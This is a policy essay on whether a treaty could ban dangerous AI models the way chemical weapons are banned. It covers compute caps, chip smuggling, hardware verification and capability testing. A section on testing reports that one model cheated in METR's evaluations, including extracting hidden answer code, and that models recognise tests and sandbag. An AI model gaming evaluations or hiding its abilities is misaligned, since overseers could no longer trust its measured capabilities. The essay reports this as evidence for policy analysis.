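Once smallpox had been eradicated, very few people had a legitimate use for the virus, so confining it to two laboratories did little harm to medicine. Closed frontier models are somewhat similar, because only a handful of companies hold the weights. Widely downloaded models are more like influenza viruses, which many laboratories keep for ordinary work.

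### What copying leaves under control

Someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. A thief with the weights of a leading model could not serve millions of customers without a large data centre, and spare capacity is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. The need for chips limits how widely someone can use a copy, which would matter if the danger came from running very many copies at once.

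Controlling chips matters less for harms that need only one copy of a model. In AISI's hacking tests, a long attack attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Epoch AI had also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. Whether chip controls can support a treaty depends on the hardware, but they clearly offer less protection as useful models become cheaper to run.

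A ban on creation would avoid the copying problem for models that do not exist yet, because there would be no file to hide or destroy. However, the ban would have to work almost every time. Inspectors who find a secretly made tonne of sarin can destroy it, but they could not undo the release of a prohibited model once a state or company had secretly trained it and published the weights. The ban would also have to cover further training of existing models, or developers could give a permitted model the prohibited ability.

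Secrecy and security can slow the spread of weights that remain private. If a data centre limited its outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a 2.8-terabyte file of weights would take 32 days to leave, which would give guards a fair chance of noticing. An insider who can reach the machines with a portable drive avoids that limit, so the building needs protection as well as the network. To guard against imitation, a company can verify its customers and look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of systematic questions. None of this prevents independent discovery. Nor would it stop a government that wants to break the ban, since that government would control both the guards and the records.

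Once weights are public, it is too late to ban their creation or secure them. Export controls offer little help either. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate such controls, excludes software "generally available to the public", as does the equivalent EU regulation. Governments could change that rule, but the copies would already be abroad. Of the three replies, only the need for chips still has some force, and it is weakest for small models that run on a home computer.

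Governments can still prepare for what open-weight models will be able to do. AISI sees the delay between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses, using the best closed systems, before anyone can download a comparable model. This is more like vaccinating a population than destroying a stockpile. The United States has kept enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population since the early 2000s.

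## Can chips and data centres stand in for a physical agent?

A ban on creating AI models would have to stop training runs, and inspectors could count the chips in a data centre much as they count reaction vessels at a chemical plant. This would meet the objection that AI is intangible, but only if training a prohibited model takes more chips than anyone can hide.

### A narrow supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones with ASML's machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. The three firms that make this memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. Anyone who monitored a few dozen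 factories would therefore see nearly every new AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a group concerned with extinction risks, think governments could also halt production if they had to.

A secret factory for leading chips is unlikely for now. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026).

The chips already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked for large sites in public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after more tracing.

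### Plutonium, thiodiglycol and chips

Critics usually compare chips with nuclear material, but chemical weapons ingredients are also a useful comparison. Thiodiglycol, a mustard-gas precursor also used in inks and dyes, is much easier to make than plutonium or a leading AI chip.

| | Plutonium | Thiodiglycol | Leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Many chemical firms could make it | Depend on a handful of suppliers |
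| Amount of concern | About 8 kg for a bomb | Tonnes for a military stockpile | Thousands of chips or more for a large training run |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves traces | Leaves chemical traces | Leave sales records; large groups need much power and cooling |
| Civilian use | Some reactor fuel | Modest | Very large |
| After use | A reactor consumes part of it | The reaction consumes it | Ready for another job |

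Chips are a better stand-in for a physical agent than the critics suggest. They are scarcer than thiodiglycol, which the Chemical Weapons Convention manages to control, and a large training run needs many of them. They are also harder to move unnoticed. Someone could carry the plutonium for a bomb in a suitcase, but 100,000 H100s would come in about 1,600 tonnes of equipment, since a server with eight of them weighs about 130 kilograms.

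Chips are worse evidence of what their owner has done than either material is, because training doesn't use them up. A chip used for a prohibited training run last month may now be used to answer customers' questions.

Nuclear inspectors find declared material easier to check than secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and how inspectors then measure it and install surveillance. For undeclared sites, inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. The earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version, although few states have tested it with a serious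 violation.

### How a compute threshold works

Governments would prefer to ban models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Several proposals therefore set a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of operations in a training run. The time a run takes is

time = C / (N × R × u)

where C is the total computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, R the operations each chip can do per second, and u the share of that speed the run actually achieves.

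An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40% is a reasonable value for u. Sixteen H100s then do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4). They reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A company with 100,000 H100s reaches 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

These examples correspond to limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would require monitoring of any run above 10²² FLOP, prohibit runs above 10²⁴, and put every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could still exceed the 10²⁴ limit, but it would take five years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them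 to a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

The arithmetic assumes that the chips never fail, the network keeps them supplied with data, the developer gets the run right the first time, and the training uses 16-bit numbers. The H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training. Scher and colleagues deal with this by counting every operation in full, whatever its format. Their estimate for 10²² FLOP on 16 H100s is about a week, which would be right if the chips ran at full speed, but in practice they run slower.

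Proposals differ on where to put the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four, with absolute caps of 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP, so the highest cap allows a thousand times as much computation as the lowest. The proposals differ partly because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and commercial interests may also play a part. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the lower caps would bar companies from training another model on the scale of those already on sale.

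### Small sites and low caps

A low cap is harder to enforce because it takes fewer chips to exceed it. The table uses the same assumptions as before, and its last column draws mostly on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s at one site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | What an observer sees outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
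| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | A very large site that draws about 100 megawatts |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below 10 megawatts.

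Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres. Unlike an office, a data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. The container with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They add that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

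Satellites therefore cannot be used to enforce a cap of 10²⁴, because 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it within a month. For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, police investigations and interviews with technicians who build data centres. These methods could work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but they are much weaker when the government itself hides them. A cap of 10²⁷ would be easier to enforce by satellite, since 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach it, but it would also allow much more powerful models.

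### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Researchers disagree about how to measure this progress, but the upper figure would quickly make almost any fixed cap on computation useless.

Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is just low enough today to prevent a certain kind of model. The table shows how much computation that model would need after two years at three rates of progress, of which 6 is a middling value.

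| Yearly improvement | Improvement after two years | Computation the model then needs | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 201 days |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 50 days |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 12 hours |

Even at the slowest rate, a run that took five years on a small unmonitored cluster would take less than seven months. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the cap to a ninth of its level, and probably look for smaller clusters too.

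Progress is uneven, so governments may get little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the slowest rate. But some techniques may help large runs more than small ones, so an average rate could overstate what a cheat with a few hundred chips would gain. A ban might also slow progress, since researchers often test new methods in large experiments.

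*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with a review at least once a year because dangerous systems would need less computation over time. But a 2025 proposal with Miotti as lead author set the absolute cap at 10²⁷ FLOP and required licences from 10²⁵. The two plans are not identical, but the change suggests that lowering a cap is hard while commercial models keep getting bigger.

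A cap on the original training run also leaves out later training, so Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. That is about a thirtieth of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Whether that much further training is safe depends on the model and the training method, and a better method would make the same amount of compute more dangerous.

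The computation a model uses to reason before it answers doesn't count towards a training cap either. If a dangerous task needed a lot of this computation, the user would need a large cluster, which inspectors might already be monitoring. If the task needed only a few chips, a limit on training would have come too late to prevent it.

Developers could also spread one training run across many sites. A hundred groups of 16 H100s, or 1,600 chips in total, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if the connections between them caused no delay. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $50 million. Real internet connections would slow the run considerably, but companies and smaller research groups keep publishing methods that need less communication between sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making those clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious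 traffic. The last two would make monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled government might disguise its traffic.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China, and the results so far suggest that scarcity alone won't keep chips where they are permitted. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Charges don't prove smuggling, but prosecutors are unlikely to have caught everyone. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged routes involving apparently legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia.

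The largest case may be Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States bars from export to China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). At about $31,000 for an H100, that would buy more than 400,000 chips. The real number is probably smaller, because the contracts may include other equipment and more expensive chips, and they do not show that anything reached China. The US government has not announced charges against Megaspeed. Nvidia is not a target of the investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

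The Megaspeed case also shows that chips leave records. The US Commerce Department's monitoring systems detected suspicious activity, and officials began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. But the inspection came at least five months after the investigation began, and 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one month.

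Some Chinese access to restricted chips did not require smuggling. The Standard reports that until recently Chinese firms could use them in foreign data centres under arrangements that US rules did not fully cover. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. In response to such routes, the Commerce Department now plans to require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, according to EconoTimes, though it exempts some recipients with US headquarters.

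Export controls are a hard test because the buyer's government has no reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty that capped training everywhere, China would have promised to declare the chips that smugglers now hide from American officials. A data centre in Malaysia would have to obey the cap no matter who rented it. But many of the smuggled chips lack proper paperwork, and Beijing would have to admit to having them, so negotiators might need to offer an amnesty for past imports. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

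Chinese chip production also weakens export controls. Chinese manufacturers have used older lithography machines to make AI chips, though these are less advanced than TSMC's. In June 2025 a senior US export-control official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, which was far below Nvidia's output but enough for a large training run. The controls become less effective as Chinese production grows, and they also give Chinese firms a reason to invest in it. This growth would be less of a threat to a treaty that included China, provided that inspectors could monitor the Chinese factories as well as the Taiwanese ones.

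### Checking what a chip is doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must distinguish permitted work from prohibited training. Giving them access to everything would expose commercial and military secrets, the same concern that made biological inspections so contentious. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to use the hardware to prove what the chips have done while revealing little else.

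The proposals include secure areas inside the processor, small devices that monitor traffic to the memory, and tamper-proof enclosures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The recording would be raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster, but inspectors would still have to check whether that use was legal.

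None of this is ready for a treaty between rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware controls as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought mechanisms that could resist a competent government would take two to five more years, although weaker versions might be ready within months. They knew of no significant progress since a 2024 study gave the same range. In August 2026 Barnett, also at MIRI, said the field still needed to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

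Good monitoring would also be useless against chips it doesn't cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a way to cheat with only a small hidden cluster. Researchers could use it to develop a prohibited training method in secret, then use the method in a larger run on monitored chips. Inspectors who reviewed the training code for the larger run might notice an unfamiliar technique, but they couldn't if that run was hidden too.

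If the electronics fail, the owner can use the cruder method of switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. This is reliable for chips the inspectors know about, but it also stops permitted work, so a government using it would deprive its economy of services already in use.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying declared chips. He thinks the main difficulties could become comparable to those nuclear inspectors have managed, if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware and governments set up a limited inspection system that they can later expand. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. He wrote this in 2023, and engineers have not yet finished developing the hardware checks.

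### Are chips controllable enough?

Horowitz and Kahn argue in an essay for AI Frontiers that chips and data centres cannot stand in for a physical agent. They compare nuclear controls to an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They expect Chinese firms to catch up, and they think open-weight models may become good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes. States would then have less need for large stocks of restricted chips, so controlling those chips would achieve less.

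The smuggling cases support their argument about export controls. To extend it to a treaty, they would have to show more than leakage. They could show, for example, that a government could gather enough undeclared chips for a prohibited run without leaving sales records, unusual power use or talkative employees, or that dangerous models will soon need so little hardware that large clusters no longer matter. Their essay does not estimate how soon either might happen or when China will catch up, and a cartel that lasts ten years could still be worth having.

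Daley favours monitoring large runs in the near term, despite his doubts about fixed limits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of the system. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now because they may not recognise when it becomes too late.

How long the near term lasts depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that a dangerous model requires 10²⁷ FLOP today and that a government can hide 10,000 H100s for a year. At 40% use, those chips would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly an eighth of what the model requires. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the hidden cluster becomes sufficient in just under two years. If it improves sixfold each year, that takes about 14 months. For a model that requires 10²⁸ FLOP, it would take about four years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

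Defenders would therefore have to show that a dangerous model needs far more computation than the largest cluster a government could hide can provide, and that restrictions on research could keep it that way. To show the first, they would need to predict much better what a model can do from the size of its training run. They would also need evidence that inspectors can find chips when someone is trying to conceal them, since the satellite test used ordinary data centres. As a first exercise, one government could hide a thousand chips on its own territory and another government's analysts could try to find them.

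## Can a test show that a model is prohibited?

If a ban depends on what models can do, someone would have to test a model to determine whether it breaks the ban, even after finding the chips. Chemical inspectors do a comparable job when they sample a tank, and they have a procedure that other laboratories can repeat.

### From the tank to the laboratory

At a chemical plant, the staff normally draw the sample while the inspectors watch. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspectors choose what to examine, and the inspected state may keep part of every sample and observe any on-site analysis. According to an OPCW poster, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. One goes to the inspected state, two are for on-site analysis, and five are kept in reserve for outside laboratories. A government that disputes the result can therefore analyse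 some of the same material itself.

The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. As Forman and Gregg (2014) describe in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, the chromatograph separates a tiny injected sample into its compounds, which come out one after another. The spectrometer then breaks up each compound and records the masses of the fragments. Software looks for the resulting pattern in the OPCW's database, which held more than 5,000 compounds in 2014. In one of their examples, two nerve agents related to VX have the same main fragments and differ only in small details, yet each matches its own database entry with a score of 97 out of 100. The method can detect a compound at one part per million, or about four drops of ink in a 200-litre barrel of water.

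The software can also hide every compound that isn't in the treaty database, so inspectors can check for nerve agents without learning a company's recipe. Daley wants a similar filter for data centres. The chemical version already works, but according to the OPCW poster, this restricted mode may prevent chemists from fully describing a sample's contents.

If the inspectors send samples away, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. According to OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by scientific advisers, the laboratories confirm a chemical's identity by comparing it with an authentic specimen or a database entry. In a yearly exercise, each laboratory gets six samples and has 15 days to identify any suspicious compounds in them, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*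 says that a laboratory that performs badly can lose its designation.

OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) required consistent results from at least two analytical techniques. A laboratory that missed a chemical lost one point, but a laboratory that reported a chemical that wasn't there failed the whole test. The harsher penalty for false reports makes sense for chemical weapons because a false accusation against a government can cause an international crisis.

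The system can also work quickly. After the sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, United Nations investigators collected samples between 26 and 29 August. Four laboratories had sent preliminary results by 10 September.

### Why the laboratories agree

A molecule of sarin has the same atoms in the same arrangement whoever made it and whichever instrument analyses it, but readings vary between instruments. In *Interlaboratory development and proposition for a new quality control sample*, Säde, Delaporte and colleagues (2023) had 11 laboratories analyse the same mixture of 27 compounds. One laboratory's instrument gave signals 100 to 1,000 times larger than the others'. After dividing each reading by the reading for one stable compound from the same run, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between the laboratories. A simple correction was enough to make the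 results comparable, though this doesn't prove that the laboratories were equally good.

Toxicity is a fairly stable property too. Once toxicologists have established that sarin is deadly, inspectors don't have to test each new batch on animals. They can determine whether a sample is dangerous by identifying the molecule and looking up its effects.

That shortcut doesn't exist for a new AI model. A hash can identify a known file but can't show the model's abilities, and no reference book lists them.

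### What a capability test measures

Suppose a treaty prohibits any model that can score above a certain limit on a set of dangerous tasks. Before the test, the examiner has to settle the elicitation and the number of attempts. Call one such combination a set-up, e, and the score it produces s(e). The treaty is concerned with the best score that anyone could practicably obtain:

C = max s(e), over all practicable set-ups e

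The examiner can try only some of these set-ups. If L is the best score among those tried, and the score is genuine, then L ≤ C. If L is above the limit, C is too. If L is below the limit, C could still be above or below it, so the test shows only that the set-ups tried did not bring the model's score above the limit.

A chemist who finds no sarin can't rule it out either, because there might be a trace too small to detect, or a full drum in the next building. But chemists can add a known amount of a chemical to a sample and check whether their instrument finds it, which is how the OPCW tests its laboratories, so they know roughly how much they could have missed. An AI examiner has no such estimate, because the estimate would have to cover prompts, tools and training methods that people may invent later.

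The gap can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. The foundation that runs it published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other set-up used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort:

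| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games are harmless, but if a treaty had prohibited models that scored above 80% on them, Astra would have been legal at every level of effort in the standard set-up and illegal at every level in the other. A bigger budget would not have corrected the error in the standard set-up, because the standard tests already cost more at every level.

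OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that the same kinds of memory feature raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the foundation's own results for Astra make the explanation credible.

Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own earlier mistake and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. Two governments arguing over a treaty violation could each choose an accurate figure that suited them.

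### When a model cheats in its exam

Examiners may also disagree about what counts as success. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

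METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how the examiner scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
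| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks.

How to score cheating depends on what a ban is for. If a treaty limited the ability to complete long projects, a stolen answer should not count, but if it limited hacking, breaking into the answer key would be evidence of that ability. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result also depends on how the test is set up.

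Researchers have also found that some models recognise when they are being tested or perform below their real ability in tests. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

### Is chemistry really so tidy?

Toxicity also depends on circumstances, such as the dose (as with botulinum toxin) and whether a person swallows, inhales or touches the substance. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by covering any chemical that "can cause" death or other harm, without naming a dose or a route of exposure. Its rule is about what a substance can do under some conditions, rather like a rule about what an AI model can do in some set-up.

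The chemical definition can be this broad because the tests of purpose, type and quantity then separate the weapons from everything else. If an AI ban had no workable test of purpose, it would have to separate prohibited models from permitted ones by capability alone.

Chemists can also miss a poison by using the wrong tool. Forman and Gregg point out that the main instrument cannot analyse ricin or saxitoxin, two toxins on the treaty's schedules, so inspectors use separate kits for them, similar to pregnancy tests. An AI examiner with the wrong set-up makes the same sort of mistake, but chemists know that their instrument misses these toxins and can buy kits that detect them.

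New poisons are harder to identify, because there may be no reference sample or database entry. A good laboratory can often work out the structure from several kinds of measurement, but the structure does not directly show how poisonous the substance is. Computer models can help estimate that. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another report by its scientific advisers, predicts that such tools will help the organisation anticipate dangerous chemicals that are missing from the schedules. It also calls for independent checks of how well AI tools detect chemicals.

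In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jogalekar (2025) argues that regulators should judge chemicals by their biological effects instead of relying on lists of structures. He cites how long it took to list the Novichok agents. Under his proposal, chemical control would depend partly on predictions of harm, and would have some of the uncertainty of AI testing.

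Biology is even closer to AI. Scientists can usually recognise a known pathogen from its genetic sequence, but they cannot reliably tell from a new one's sequence how easily it will spread or how ill it will make people. Both also depend on the host, existing immunity and the environment. Many bacteria produce their toxins only under certain conditions, so a culture may look harmless in one experiment but not in another. The BWC avoids this problem by banning agents according to their purpose, so it applies without a test of how dangerous they are. The contrast with AI is therefore strong for known chemicals, weaker for new ones, and weakest for pathogens.

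### Four rules and their mistakes

Treaty drafters could try several ways of dealing with the uncertainty, but each would ban some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

| Rule | Harmless models it might ban | Dangerous models it might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a model once someone demonstrates the ability | Few, mainly through leaked answers, lucky runs or tools that did most of the work | Any model whose ability testers have not yet brought out |
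| Ban a model that comes within a safety margin of the limit | Many ordinary models, if the margin is wide | Models that improve by more than the margin in a better set-up |
| Make the developer show that the model is safe | Models whose developers cannot afford the tests | Models whose developers test badly or don't want to find anything |
| Ban according to a measurable proxy | Large models with harmless uses | Small or efficient models with dangerous abilities |

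A ban based on demonstrated ability is the easiest to defend in a dispute, since the accuser can repeat the demonstration. But it should not simply copy the OPCW's use of two laboratories. Suppose each laboratory has a 30% chance of missing a real ability, and their mistakes are independent. If both have to find the ability, the rule misses 51% of dangerous models (1 − 0.7²). If one success is enough, it misses 9% (0.3²). Once one laboratory succeeds, the other should try to reproduce that run with the same set-up, rather than search separately and report a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

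A common test procedure would make the laboratories agree more often, but they could all make the same error. Every laboratory that used the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up might find that Astra scored about 60%, even if a different set-up would produce a higher score. The foundation has a good reason to use the standard set-up, which is to compare models on equal terms, but a ban would have to be based on the highest score a model can achieve.

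A model could also be legal for months and then become illegal when someone finds a better prompt. Nobody can recall a model after an open release, so a danger missed beforehand is harder to correct than a false alarm. The OPCW's marking scheme penalizes false alarms heavily, so it would be poorly suited to tests before an open release.

Safety margins are meant to catch some of the abilities that testers miss, but it is hard to choose their size. Under a hypothetical limit of 100 hours on METR's time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass easily, with 11.3 hours by METR's usual rule. But the estimate that counts cheating as success is at least 24 times higher, and dividing the limit by 24 to allow for that gap would ban every model with a measured horizon above about four hours. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and an upper bound of 350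 minutes, so a margin of little more than two would have covered the stated uncertainty. METR judged that model a low-risk step despite the wide range. A margin that seems generous for one model may be too small for its successor, and a confidence interval does not account for set-ups that nobody has tried.

Drafters could instead move the burden of proof to the developer. Nobody could prove that a model can never do something, so a rule demanding that proof would ban every capable model. A more practical rule would require the developer to document that competent people had tried to bring out the forbidden ability, with a stated budget, suitable tools and further training, and had failed. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires proof of effort in an unusual case. If a member has a facility in a non-member's territory and cannot get inspectors in, it must demonstrate that it took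 all necessary measures to get them in.

The burden of proof could also shift in stages. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors who find something ambiguous ask the host for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, they record the ambiguity in their report, and it can go to the Director-General and then to the organisation's Executive Council. An AI treaty could similarly let developers proceed until a model partly succeeded on a test, for example by completing half the steps of a forbidden task. The developer would then have to explain why the model could not do the rest. This would spare the developers of most harmless models a costly investigation, but the process would never start if a model hid its ability or was tested badly.

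Any version that relies on developers needs outside examiners with secure rights. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model without the usual safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information and made no changes to its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A government has much less control over an inspection report on a chemical plant in its country. It receives the report and can attach comments, but it has no right to approve the text.

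METR also thinks that ordinary tests before release cannot check for some risks, because an examiner would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A treaty could grant that access, but this would expose more secrets of the kind that companies and governments wanted to protect when they resisted inspection in biology.

The remaining option is to define prohibited models by something examiners can measure consistently, rather than by ability. The most obvious choice is the computation used in training. Drafters could also use a score on general tests, but developers would then have a reason to make a capable model do badly, whereas they now tune their models to do well on public tests.

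Proxies are more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which to ban, like the CWC's schedules. An AI treaty could require tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and prohibit any model in which one examiner demonstrates a forbidden ability and another can reproduce the result. A model below the threshold with the same ability would still be illegal, but nobody would be required to test it.

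## Would states give up a technology they expect to be decisive?

Even a perfect test for prohibited models would achieve nothing if the leading powers refused to join the treaty, and many sceptics expect them to refuse. These sceptics think governments gave up chemical weapons because they had little use for them, whereas the United States and China both expect AI to make them richer and stronger.

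### How useful was gas?

Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *If Chemical Weapons Return, We’re All in Danger* (2025). Scharre and Lamberth give the same number of deaths, which is less than 1% of the 17 million people killed in the war. They count 66 million gas shells fired, or about 50 for each casualty and more than 700 for each death. The true ratios were somewhat higher, because some victims breathed gas from canisters rather than shells.

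Gas worked best as a surprise. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers, and others fled. But German infantry hesitated to advance into their own gas and failed to exploit the gap in the French line. A few months later, at Loos, British chlorine hung between the trenches until a breeze blew it back over the British. Both sides then switched to gas shells and improved their protection against gas, which never broke the stalemate.

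The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) that modern armies gave up gas because it works badly for them. A mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, less together than a rifle, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Most nerve agents are expensive and don't keep well. Mustard gas keeps, but an army needs tens of thousands of tonnes of it. An army that relies on fast movement would also have to cross the ground it had contaminated. Devereaux's best evidence is that the United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but have stayed out of the treaties banning landmines and cluster bombs, which they expect to need.

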